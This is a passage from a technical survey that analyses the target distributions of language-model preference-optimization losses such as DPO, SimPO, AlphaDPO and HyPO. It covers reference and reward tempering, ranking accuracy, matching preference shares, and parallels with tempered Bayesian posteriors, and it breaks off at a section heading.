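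The difference also shows in the choice of the next token. According to *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), tempering the whole response gives token v a probability proportional to

π_ref(v | text so far)^ρ · Σ π_ref(continuation | text so far, v)^ρ,

where the sum runs over all continuations up to the maximum length. Token-level tempering leaves out the sum. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, express the gap through the Rényi entropy of the continuations, H_ρ = log(Σ q^ρ)/(1 − ρ), where q is their distribution. The odds of token v against token w under whole-response tempering equal the token-level odds times

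exp( (1 − ρ) · [H_ρ(after v) − H_ρ(after w)] ).

They state the result for ρ > 1, where it favours tokens with predictable continuations. The algebra also holds for ρ between 0 and 1, where the preference reverses. An example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) illustrates both directions. The first token is *a* (60%) or *b* (40%). The two possible second tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% after *a*, and 50% each after *b*.

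| Power | Share starting with *b*, whole response tempered | Share starting with *b*, each token tempered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.3% | 30.8% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 47.7% | 45.0% |

The end token has zero continuation entropy, the lowest possible, because nothing can follow it. Flattening whole responses therefore makes stopping less likely than token-level tempering does, wherever the text could continue in more than one way.

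### What SimPO optimizes

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference and divide each log-probability by the length of the response:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l) − γ ).

SimPO was designed to make the training score match the quantity that guides generation, roughly the average log-probability per token. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average in only about half of the SimPO paper's training pairs.

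Length normalization changes the target. With γ = 0, the optimum satisfies (β/|y|) · log π(y) = r(y) − λ for some constant λ, so

π*(y) = exp( |y| · (r(y) − λ)/β ).

DPO absorbs the corresponding constant into Z. Here the constant, λ, multiplies the length, and with a length cap exactly one value of λ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the raters are indifferent, the solution is π*(y) = V^(−|y|), the policy that picks every token uniformly at random. Its probabilities sum to one even without a cap, though with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens its responses would average 128,000 tokens.

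The reward power is |y|/β, so SimPO needs a much larger β than DPO. Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2 and 2.5. For a 200-token response, β = 2 gives a reward power of 100, the same as DPO at β = 0.01.

Without normalization, the optimum makes two equally good responses equally probable, even if one has 100 tokens and the other 200. If the shorter one averages a log-probability of −1 per token, the longer one has to average −0.5. Its tokens must be much more predictable, and repetition is an easy way to make them so. With normalization, both can average −1. This fits what Meng and colleagues saw when they removed the normalization. The output was long and repetitive, and the rank correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for SimPO and 0.59 for DPO. The correlation is an imperfect guide to output length, since their DPO models wrote responses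 about as long as the SimPO models did.

The benefit may also depend on tuning. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's own, removing the normalization cut the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral 7B model from 32.1% to 19.1%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the same change to the same base model in *AlphaDPO*. The length-controlled rate barely moved (30.2% to 30.5%), while the rate without length control rose from 32.1% to 38.2%.

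The margin γ has a different effect. The loss subtracts it from the winner's lead, whichever response won, so the optimal score difference stays at zero for an evenly split pair and moves further from zero for every other pair. For an 80/20 split, setting γ = 1 raises the optimal difference from 1.39 to 2.15, which corresponds to a 90% preference.

Stretched differences are not additive. If raters prefer A to B and B to C by 80/20, the Bradley-Terry model implies odds of 16 to 1 for A over C. With γ = 1, the best difference is 2.15 for each of the first two pairs, which sums to 4.30, but the best difference between A and C is 3.72. No policy can match all three differences, so the optimum depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The closed formula for π* therefore holds only at γ = 0.

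### Is SimPO a form of DPO with a uniform reference?

One version of this claim is exactly right. Take DPO, divide its implicit reward by the length of the response, and use the token-uniform reference V^(−|y|). The implicit reward is then

(β/|y|) · [log π(y) + |y| · log V] = (β/|y|) · log π(y) + β · log V,

and the last term cancels within each pair. SimPO without its margin is thus length-normalized DPO with a token-uniform reference.

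Wu and colleagues also derive the margin γ from the uniform reference. In their theorem, γ = β · [log U(y_w) − log U(y_l)], which they call a constant. If U gives all responses the same probability, this constant is zero. Their proof instead uses U(y) = V^(−|y|), which makes γ equal to β · (|y_l| − |y_w|) · log V. At β = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 128,000, a length difference of one token changes γ by 1.18. They justify treating γ as constant by assigning winners and losers to distinct subsets of the vocabulary, but both responses are sequences over the same vocabulary.

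In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) more accurately describe the margin as a constant that replaces DPO's variable reference term. To produce this constant, a reference would have to favour the winner by the same factor in every pair. No distribution can do that when raters disagree about a pair. It is also impossible when A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, because a factor of k in each of the first two pairs makes the factor k² in the third.

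Tutunov and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming that no response both wins and loses for the same prompt. They then find that SimPO's prior is π^(1−1/|y|) · exp(±γ/(2β)), with the plus sign for winners. This prior is not uniform, because it depends on both the trained policy and the label. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* treats length normalization and the margin as practical additions that do not follow from its derivation. It also says that these additions preserve the connection to maximum-entropy learning, which is true of the derivation's starting point but not of the target.

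### AlphaDPO and the negative power

AlphaDPO puts the policy into the reference. Wu and colleagues define an implicit reference

π̂_ref(y) ∝ U(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y))^α.

Take U as uniform over responses and leave out the practical adjustments for now. Substituting π̂_ref into the DPO loss gives the implicit reward

β · log π − αβ · (log π − log π_ref) = β(1 − α) · log π + αβ · log π_ref.

The coefficients are a = β(1 − α) and b = −αβ. For α below 1, solving for the policy gives

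π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(−α/(1−α)) · exp( r(y)/(β(1 − α)) ).

The reference is now raised to a negative power, so the target favours responses with low probability under the reference. At α = 0.2 the power is −0.25, and a string with reference probability 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ gets a prior weight of 10¹⁰⁰. The normalization problem is worse than with a uniform prior. Wu and colleagues suggest that α = 1 corresponds to DPO, but at that value the policy cancels out of the idealized loss. No α gives DPO, because that would require a = b.

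The loss they actually train differs in several ways:

L = −log σ( u − sg[γ + α · M*] ).

Here u is SimPO's length-normalized score difference, and M is the difference in DPO's implicit reward between the two responses. M* is M after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation s over the training data. The optimizer treats the contents of the stop-gradient sg[·] as fixed at each step.

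In the idealized loss, the stop-gradient would merely multiply every gradient by 1/(1 − α) and leave the solution alone. The standardization matters more. For two responses of equal length n, the coefficients become

a = β/n − αβ/s and b = −αβ/s.

The reference coefficient is still negative, but its size changes during training as s changes. Standardization also keeps the correction small. Wu and colleagues use α between 0.05 and 0.2, so α · M* rarely exceeds a few tenths. In practice, AlphaDPO is close to SimPO with margins that vary slightly between pairs, and the negative-power formula describes the direction of the change better than its size.

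These coefficients also suggest why the stop-gradient was essential in one experiment. Early in training, the policy is still near the reference, s is small, and a can be negative. Without the stop-gradient, the optimizer would lower the probability of preferred responses. Removing the stop-gradient reduced the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 model from 58.7% to 2.7%, though a Mistral model fell only from 32.3% to 27.2%.

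Wu and colleagues also tried references with a fixed power, but the results are weak evidence for either sign. The positive power, U · π_ref^α, amounts to reference-only tempering with length normalization. It and the negative power, U · π_ref^(−α), both scored 56.3% on Llama 3, against 55.6% for the uniform reference. On Mistral the negative power did better, with 32.2% against 28.6%.

### References that move during training

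Other methods replace the reference with a better model. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first trains a policy with DPO or SimPO, then uses the result as the reference for a second DPO run that starts again from the original model. If the first run is DPO and reaches its target, the second has the target

[π_ref · exp(r/β)] · exp(r/β) = π_ref · exp(2r/β).

This is the ordinary DPO target at half the β. *Pre-DPO* instead explains the method as a way to give useful pairs more weight. In the ideal case such weights affect only the path of training, but with limited data and a single pass they may well affect the result.

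*ATLAS* (2026) updates the reference in phases, and each new policy must pass a separate check before it becomes the next reference. If k phases used the same preferences and each reached its optimum, the target would be π_ref · exp(kr/β). In the 80/20 example with a 10% reference and β = 1, A's probability would be 31% after one phase, 64% after two and 88% after three. A moving reference therefore tempers the reward. The original reference keeps its power of 1, but the reward's weight grows with each phase, so the reward gradually dominates the target.

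### Changing the reference pair by pair

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose HyPO, which replaces the reference's log-probability margin for the preferred response with zero whenever it is negative. The reference therefore affects the loss only when it ranks the pair the same way as the label. A smooth version rounds off the corner at zero. They call pairs with a negative margin pessimistic. About 45% of pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset were pessimistic even with a reference already trained by SimPO.

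One objection to DPO is that, when the reference prefers the rejected response, the gradient shrinks too early. With β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, the gradient weight is only 0.12, although the policy still prefers the rejected response. This is consistent with DPO's target, however, because the reference is supposed to outweigh weak preferences.

When raters disagree, the same pair appears with both labels, and HyPO clips the reference for only one of the labels. Solving for the optimum in the 80/20 example with β = 1 gives the following values of π*(A).

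| Loss | π_ref(A) = 10% | π_ref(A) = 50% | π_ref(A) = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 31% | 80% | 97% |
| No reference (b = 0) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| HyPO | 76% | 80% | 97% |
| Idealized AlphaDPO, α = 0.2 | 91% | 85% | 77% |

HyPO keeps nearly all of the reference's influence where the reference agrees with the majority of raters and removes most of it elsewhere. When raters are evenly divided, its optimum has half the reference's log-odds, which is equivalent to raising the reference to the power 0.5. The effective power depends on the preferences, so no single exponent describes the method.

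HyPO beat DPO in 55.9% of direct comparisons when both used the same starting model and reference. Yuan and colleagues' full method adds a SimPO-trained reference and a constant margin, and it outscored DPO by an average of 8.9 points on two Llama 3 models. Clipping alone accounts for 4.7 of those points. They acknowledge that HyPO may amplify the error when the label is wrong and the reference is right.

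*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* keeps the reference but chooses a separate β for each pair, so the reference power is always 1 while the reward power varies by pair. As with SimPO's margin, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C need not sum to the log-odds of A over C, so there may be no policy that fits every pair.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) argues that the reference is unnecessary when the model generates the responses. On regenerated UltraFeedback responses, the reference margins varied less and averaged closer to zero than on the original ones. An average near zero is weak evidence for dropping the reference, because large positive and negative margins can cancel. The smaller spread is better evidence, but whether the reference can be dropped depends on how large that spread, multiplied by b, is compared with the reward differences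 in the data.

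## Four senses in which the target can reflect preferences

A model can reflect human preferences in at least four senses, and a target distribution can do well in some while failing badly in others. Each sense gives a test for the target π* ∝ π_ref^(b/a) · exp(r/a).

1. **Pair test.** The implicit reward, a · log π − b · log π_ref, gives the right probability that a rater prefers one response to another.
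2. **Order test.** Of any two responses, the one that most raters prefer is also more probable under the policy.
3. **Share test.** The policy's probabilities equal the preference shares, exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r). If raters split 80/20 between the only two responses, the policy produces them 80% and 20% of the time.
4. **Reward test.** Responses drawn from the policy have a high expected reward, or a high win rate, which is the probability that a rater prefers them to another model's responses. This one is a matter of degree.

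Take a prompt with three possible responses, where π_ref = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and exp(r) = (1, 2, 4). Raters prefer y₂ to y₁ and y₃ to y₂ by 2 to 1, and y₃ to y₁ by 4 to 1, which is the 80/20 split again. The reference policy ranks the responses in the opposite order. The preference shares are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

| a | b | π* for y₁, y₂, y₃ | Order test | Distance from shares | Expected reward | Win rate against π_ref |
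|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.467, 0.267, 0.267 | fails | 0.32 | 0.55 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.279, 0.299, 0.422 | passes | 0.15 | 0.79 | 61% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.143, 0.286, 0.571 | passes | 0 | 0.99 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.000, 0.002, 0.998 | passes | 0.43 | 1.38 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.067, 0.208, 0.725 | passes | 0.15 | 1.15 | 69% |

The distance is how much probability would have to move to match the preference shares. The table has no column for the pair test because every row passes it.

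### The pair test

The target passes this test for every a > 0 and b ≥ 0, because the derivation of π* began by setting differences in the implicit reward equal to differences in r. This assumes the ideal conditions from before, including a correct Bradley-Terry model. (A later section drops that assumption.)

In the top row of the table, π* makes y₁ nearly twice as probable as y₃. The implicit reward still favours y₃ by log(0.267/0.467) − log(0.1/0.7) = 1.39, which corresponds to the correct 80% preference. So the model scores these responses correctly but generates the worst one most often. The pair test measures how well the model scores responses, and it hardly constrains the samples from π* that users get.

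### What decides the order

Since the order depends only on r + b · log π_ref, π* ranks y₁ above y₂ exactly when

r(y₁) − r(y₂) > b · log[π_ref(y₂)/π_ref(y₁)].

In the example, y₂ beats y₁ if b is below log 2 / log 3.5, or about 0.55. y₃ beats y₁ if b is below 0.71, and beats y₂ if b is below exactly 1, which is why y₂ and y₃ tie in the top row. All three responses are therefore in the right order only if b is below about 0.55. Lowering a cannot correct a wrong order. At b = 1, lowering a from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of y₁, the response raters like least, from 47% to 99%.

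For real responses, a majority can overcome only a limited gap in reference log-probability. At b = 0.1, the largest gap it can overcome is about 4 for a 60/40 majority, 14 for an 80/20 majority, and 46 for a 99/1 majority. The gap of 50 in the earlier example is too large for all three.

### Ranking accuracy in trained models

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) applied the order test to models of that time. It measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models it tested scored below 60% on common datasets.

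They also calculated the ranking accuracy that perfect training would achieve, which they call the idealized ranking accuracy. When a = b = β and a share p of raters prefer y_w, the target's odds are the reference's odds times (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). The idealized accuracy is the share of pairs for which this product exceeds 1. The table gives their figures for the AlpacaFarm validation data, with the median idealized accuracy over several values of β and the range in brackets.

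| Model | Accuracy | Idealized | Accuracy, length-normalized | Idealized, length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% (90–100) | 54% | 98% (86–100) |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% (91–100) | 53% | 97% (87–100) |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% (67–100) | 54% | 73% (73–97) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% (91–100) | 53% | 97% (87–100) |

The gaps to the median range from 19 to 59 points. Some accuracies fall below 50% because preferred responses are usually longer, and every extra token lowers a response's probability.

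Some of the gap may arise because the idealized figure assumes perfect training on these pairs, whereas Zephyr, for one, learned from a different preference dataset. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their own training runs by measuring accuracy on the training pairs. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When the validation loss in the Pythia run reached its lowest point, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference had misranked. The loss had fallen steadily, mostly because the margin grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

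A short calculation explains how that can happen. Let c be the reference's log-probability gap in favour of the rejected response. The margin in the general loss is then a · [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] + b · c, so the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its loss is at most −log σ(b · c). Chen and colleagues prove this for DPO, and in the general version the threshold again depends on b but not a. With b = 0.1 and c = 50, the loss on that pair has to fall from 0.69 to below 0.007, which requires a margin of 5. If raters split 80/20 on the pair, the best possible margin is 1.39, so the ranking should never flip. However, the idealized accuracy already accounts for such cases, so the low scores mostly reflect how far training stops from its target.

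Chen and colleagues then multiplied the reference term by a factor γ between 0 and 2, which is reference-only tempering with a = β and b = γβ. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights stayed close to the reference model's. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The two measures agreed better at large γ. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

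Later work suggests that forcing misranked pairs into order is a poor use of training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, multiplied the DPO loss on each pair by q^0.05, where q is the model's current probability for the label. This takes weight away from misranked pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B was 54.7%, against 48.2% for DPO, and that of Mistral 7B was 22.5% against 20.6%. Putting extra weight on the misranked pairs did worse than DPO. The gain has a small price on the pair test, since for an 80/20 split the modified loss settles at an implied preference of about 82%. (Strictly, this is only a local minimum. The factor also makes the loss vanish as the margin goes to infinity in either direction.)

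A model's rankings of responses can improve when its training data contain more rankings. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares losses that learn from ranked lists of responses, and all of them raised the rank correlation with the target order above that of the untrained baselines. The paper's own method was usually among the best on this measure, and one version had the highest win rate on three of four models. The title of Chen and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong as a general statement, though their explanation of why DPO leaves so many pairs misranked still holds.

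### When probabilities equal preference shares

Setting π*(y) equal to the preference share of y and taking logarithms gives a condition for every response:

b · log π_ref(y) = (a − 1) · r(y) + constant.

This holds for all references and rewards only if a = 1 and b = 0. Particular references allow other solutions. A uniform reference works with a = 1 and any b. A reference that has moved halfway to the preferences, π_ref ∝ exp(r/2), works with a = b = 2, but nobody would know in advance that their reference had this form.

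DPO's usual settings are far from any of this. Slocum and colleagues treat how training turns a divided population's views into a single policy as a social choice problem. For two responses, they write DPO's target as π_ref(y) · p(y)^(1/β), where p(y) is the share of raters who prefer y. At β = 0.1, as shown earlier, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%.

That figure assumes that the reference gives both responses the same probability. To bring the target back to 80%, the reference would have to favour the minority's response by 262,144 to 1. This is a gap of 12.5 in log-probability, which is ordinary for whole responses. With a gap of 50, the target would produce the minority's response almost every time. So at β = 0.1 the target is usually nearly certain to produce one of the two responses, but not always the one the majority prefers.

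Slocum and colleagues state that Soft Preference Learning recovers proportional representation when the policy coefficient α is 1. The target at that setting is π_ref^β · p, and their formal corollary adds that the result is "weighted by a reference policy prior". How much the factor π_ref^β matters depends on the responses. At β = 0.1, the value used in their experiments, an 80% preference becomes 76% if the reference policy gives the preferred response 10%, which is close enough for most purposes, but it becomes 2.6% if the reference log-probability of that response is lower by 50.

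The corollary also calls the method a proper scoring rule, meaning a loss whose average is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. For the probabilities that the implicit reward assigns to the labels, this is the pair test and holds at every α, but for the probabilities with which the model produces responses, it holds only if the reference factor is constant.

#### A reference that is already right

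Suppose the reference already has the correct shares, π_ref ∝ exp(r). The condition then becomes a = 1 + b, which DPO cannot satisfy. DPO's target is proportional to exp((1 + 1/β)r), so at β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 under the reference become more than 4 million to 1 under the target.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, extend this criticism to losses that depend on the policy and the reference only through the ratio π/π_ref, a family that includes DPO and many of its relatives. Under mild conditions, such a loss cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference is poor without also moving it away from the correct shares on prompts where the reference is perfect. These losses also cannot take the policy from the preference shares to the reference as the regularization coefficient grows. When the coefficient is small, DPO gives the single best response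 rather than the preference shares.

In their simulation with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DPO put all its probability on the first response. This was expected, because the coefficient was 0.00001, which means a reward power of 100,000. Their method, EXPO, recovered the shares. One version of EXPO minimizes log(1 + π(y_l)/π(y_w)), which is the general loss at a = 1 and b = 0. It adds a separate penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), to keep the policy near the reference.

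Unequal coefficients can meet both of their requirements without leaving the pairwise loss. With a = 1 + b the target becomes

π* ∝ π_ref^(b/(1+b)) · exp(r)^(1/(1+b)),

a weighted geometric average of the reference and the preference shares. It equals the shares at b = 0, approaches the reference as b grows, and leaves a correct reference alone. In the three-response example, b = 0.5 and a = 1.5 give (0.297, 0.311, 0.392). The corresponding objective is the expected reward plus the entropy with weight 1, minus b times the usual KL penalty. The theorems of Hu and colleagues do not rule this out, because with a ≠ b the loss no longer depends on the ratio π/π_ref alone.

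### Preference matching and preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the share test, which they call preference matching, and ask which regularizer would pass it. They maximize Σ π_i · (r_i + R(π_i)) for an unknown function R. At the maximum, the derivative is the same for every response:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i · R′(π_i) = constant.

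Matching requires r_i = log π_i + constant. Substituting this, and noticing that R + π · R′ is the derivative of π · R, gives

d/dπ [π · R(π)] = −log π + constant,

and integrating gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The constant C₁ changes nothing. The last term averages to C₂ times the number of responses, so it changes nothing either. Only −log π remains, and its average is the entropy. A regularizer that always yields the preference shares must therefore be the entropy with a weight of exactly 1 and no reference, the point a = 1, b = 0. Letting R depend on the response adds no useful freedom, so a KL penalty cannot pass in general, and other divergences from the reference fail as well.

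Xiao and colleagues call the extreme failure preference collapse, in which the policy virtually disregards minority preferences. They analyse β = 1 and attribute the collapse to the reference, whereas Slocum and colleagues describe something similar but trace it to a small β. Both explanations are right for their own case, because a small β inflates the raters' log-odds and a large β keeps the target close to the reference. When Xiao and colleagues drew two responses per prompt, the reference usually gave one of them almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that the reference's imbalance is largely due to differences in length.

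Removing the reference worked badly on real models. They measured perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability per token, where lower values generally mean more natural text. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity was 2,344 after training with the entropy alone and about 7 after ordinary RLHF. The difference was much smaller for Llama 2 7B, at 7.15 with the entropy alone and 5.48 with ordinary RLHF. Their explanation, which applies to any flat prior over strings, is that nearly all strings are meaningless and the reward model never learned to score them.

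Their repair applies only the entropy term to responses whose reference probability is above a threshold, and the ordinary KL penalty to the rest. Among the responses above the threshold, the target's relative probabilities then match preferences exactly. But they tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and hardly any complete response has a probability that high, so the threshold presumably applies to single tokens. In that case the target is exp(r) times the product of the reference probabilities of all the tokens below the threshold, and it matches preferences only among responses made entirely of tokens above it. At a threshold of 0.3, at most three tokens qualify at each step.

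The gate brought the models closer to the reward model. Xiao and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two sampled responses and the reward model's preference between them. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A value of 1.57 is still far from a match, since a policy that gave both responses equal probability would have a divergence of only 0.22 when the reward model's preference was 80/20. The Llama responses also grew from an average of 108 tokens to 254, as expected with a weaker reference.

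### Shares of strings and shares of opinions

Advocates of proportional output usually want the proportions to hold for opinions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes this aim, called distributional pluralism, with the example of a model that expresses a view 70% of the time when 70% of a population holds it. The share test applies to individual responses, which is a different requirement whenever one opinion can be phrased in more ways than another.

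Suppose 80% of raters prefer opinion A to opinion B, however either is worded, and there are 10 ways to phrase A and 90 ways to phrase B. At a = 1 and b = 0, each phrasing of A is four times as probable as each phrasing of B. The total probabilities of A and B are therefore in the ratio 40 to 90, so the model expresses A only 31% of the time. This matches the earlier two-response example, where the reference gave A 10%, because without the reference, A's 10% share of the phrasings has the same effect. A model with b = 0 can thus pass the share test perfectly and still express the majority opinion less often than the minority one.

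Pairwise comparisons also don't determine what proportion of people have a given response as their favourite. Slocum and colleagues read exp(r)/Σ exp(r) as that proportion, which requires the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to choices among many options. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, so Bradley-Terry fits perfectly with equal rewards, and the matching policy gives each response a third of the probability, even though B is nobody's favourite. Pairwise data cannot settle whether B deserves a third, as a compromise that nobody ranks last, or nothing.

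### Expected reward and win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, is the only evaluation of a model that preference data can support by themselves. They require first that, when the model and its opponent each give one fixed response, the score rises with the probability that raters prefer the model's. Second, the score of a mixture of two policies must be the same mixture of their scores, and likewise for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. Only averages of some increasing function of the preference probability satisfy both conditions. If that function is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the average is the model's expected reward minus the opponent's.

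Any score that obeys the mixture condition is linear in the policy, so its maximum is always at a policy that gives a single response every time. In the three-response example, a policy that produces only y₃ wins 74% of comparisons with the reference, while one that matches the preference shares wins 66%. No score of this kind can rank the shares above every single-response policy. Someone who wants a model to represent a divided population has to reject the condition, because they care about the distribution of answers as well as the average quality of each.

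How a and b affect the expected reward follows from differentiating it, with variances and covariances taken under π*:

- Increasing 1/a with a = b changes it at the rate Var(r), which is never negative.
- Increasing 1/a at constant b changes it at the rate Var(r) + b · Cov(r, log π_ref).
- Increasing b at constant a changes it at the rate Cov(r, log π_ref)/a.

Reward tempering with a smaller β therefore never hurts on this test, but global sharpening can. At b = 1 in the example, halving a from 1 to 0.5 lowers the expected reward from 0.55 to 0.41, because the target concentrates on y₁. Weakening the reference helps only if the reference tends to favour the wrong responses, as it does by construction in the example. If π_ref mostly separates sensible text from nonsense, the covariance is positive and lowering b reduces the expected reward.

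Zhang and Ranganath also explain that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to win rate because it is measured on pairs of responses from a dataset, which the model may almost never write itself. Similarly, a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, so they suggest choosing among saved versions of a model by win rate rather than by loss. Methods that optimize win rate directly, including RLHF, have better guarantees but did worse than expected in the paper's experiments because the optimization is hard.

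A restricted policy can fail even when the target would succeed. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) simulates three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one adjustable parameter. DPO gave the best response the lowest probability, 21%, and the average reward was about 0.9. When each pair appeared equally often in the data, DPO gave the best response a probability of 48% and the average reward rose to 1.17.

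### Should the target match preference shares?

A model that passes the share test can be useful. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that consults a model about adding a vegan or a spicy meat dish. A 90/10 split among customers and a 20/80 split call for different menus, and a model that always names the more popular dish doesn't show how divided the customers are. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), many papers measure the mismatch between a model's output distribution and a population's, but few try to correct it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can match the overall distribution and still systematically misrepresent particular groups.

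One objection is that disagreement may be error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in the helpfulness and harmlessness data they train on, and that much of this is probably random. If each rater gets a factual question wrong 20% of the time, the data split 80/20, and a matching policy gives the wrong answer to one user in five. A smaller a works like a majority vote and removes most of those errors. But an 80/20 split over a matter of taste looks the same in the data, and a majority vote there erases a real minority view. A single pair of coefficients treats both cases alike. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for matching only on prompts without a single correct answer, so someone has to identify those prompts. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with α between β and 1.

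The reference also supplies knowledge that preference pairs leave out. Raters usually compare two readable responses from a competent model, so their choices contain little information about grammar and none about the many bad strings they never saw. The perplexity of 2,344 suggests what can happen without this knowledge. This is an argument for some b > 0, but not for b = a in particular.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, do argue for b = a, by questioning what the labels measure. Perhaps preferences describe the change that the reference needs. Write π_new for the policy one would like to have, and suppose that exp(r) is proportional to (π_new/π_ref)^β. The general target is then

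π* ∝ π_ref^((b−β)/a) · π_new^(β/a),

which equals π_new for every choice of the two policies only if a = b = β. With b = 0, training would recover the correction and lose the thing it was meant to correct.

Such labels can arise when the preferred response always comes from π_ref and the rejected one from a worse model that differs from π_ref in just the right way, so that the label records which model wrote the text. In simulations built this way, DPO recovered π_new, while SimPO and three other losses did not get as close. Won and colleagues compared training with and without the reference on real instruction-following data, and concluded that the preferences are better understood as a correction to the reference than as a description of the desired policy. This is weak evidence about what raters mean by their choices, because training with the reference also helps preserve its fluency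 and could do better under either interpretation.

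## Three ways to temper a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood and gives each of them the exponent 1. Statisticians also use other exponents, to guard against a wrong model, to discount old data or to get better predictions. For a parameter θ with prior π(θ) and likelihood L(θ), the variants all have the form

p(θ) ∝ π(θ)^ρ · L(θ)^η.

- **Power posterior:** only the likelihood's exponent η changes, and ρ stays at 1.
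- **Cold or warm posterior:** both exponents equal 1/T. The posterior is cold if the temperature T is below 1 and warm if it is above 1.
- **Tempered prior:** only ρ changes, and η stays at 1.

Papers use these names differently. Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, calls the power posterior "tempered". Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, uses "cold" when only the likelihood has extra weight.

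### A Gaussian example

Suppose an unknown mean θ has a Gaussian prior with mean μ₀ and variance τ². The data are n observations with average x̄, each with Gaussian noise of known variance s². The prior has precision (inverse variance) P = 1/τ², and the data have precision D = n/s². Raising a Gaussian density to a power multiplies its precision by that power, so tempering gives the following posteriors.

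| Posterior | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Power | (Pμ₀ + ηDx̄)/(P + ηD) | 1/(P + ηD) |
| Cold or warm | (Pμ₀ + Dx̄)/(P + D) | T/(P + D) |
| Tempered prior | (ρPμ₀ + Dx̄)/(ρP + D) | 1/(ρP + D) |

With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1, and three observations with noise variance 1 and average 4, the numbers are:

| Posterior | ρ | η | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
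| Power, η = 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.43 | 0.14 |
| Power, η = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| Cold, T = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.125 |
| Warm, T = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Tempered prior, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.43 | 0.29 |
| Tempered prior, ρ = 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.40 | 0.20 |

Doubling the likelihood's exponent gives the same mean as halving the prior's, because the mean depends only on the ratio ρ/η. The variance depends on the size of both exponents.

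The target of the general preference loss has the same form, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r) in the role of the likelihood, ρ = b/a and η = 1/a. The ratio ρ/η is then b, which is why b alone decides the order of the responses. The three movements in the (a, b) plane match the three variants:

- Reward tempering keeps ρ at 1 and gives a power posterior with η = 1/β.
- Global tempering gives a cold or warm version of the DPO target for β = b, with T = a/b.
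- Reference-only tempering changes ρ at constant η, so it tempers the prior.

Tempering a Gaussian prior only rescales its variance, so the result is still Gaussian however small the exponent. Aitchison points out that a cold posterior with prior variance τ² therefore equals a power posterior with η = 1/T and prior variance Tτ². In the example, the cold posterior at T = 0.5 is the same as a power posterior with η = 2 and a prior variance of 0.5. A distribution over text has no variance parameter to adjust, and, as shown earlier, its sum may be infinite after flattening.

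### When a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior

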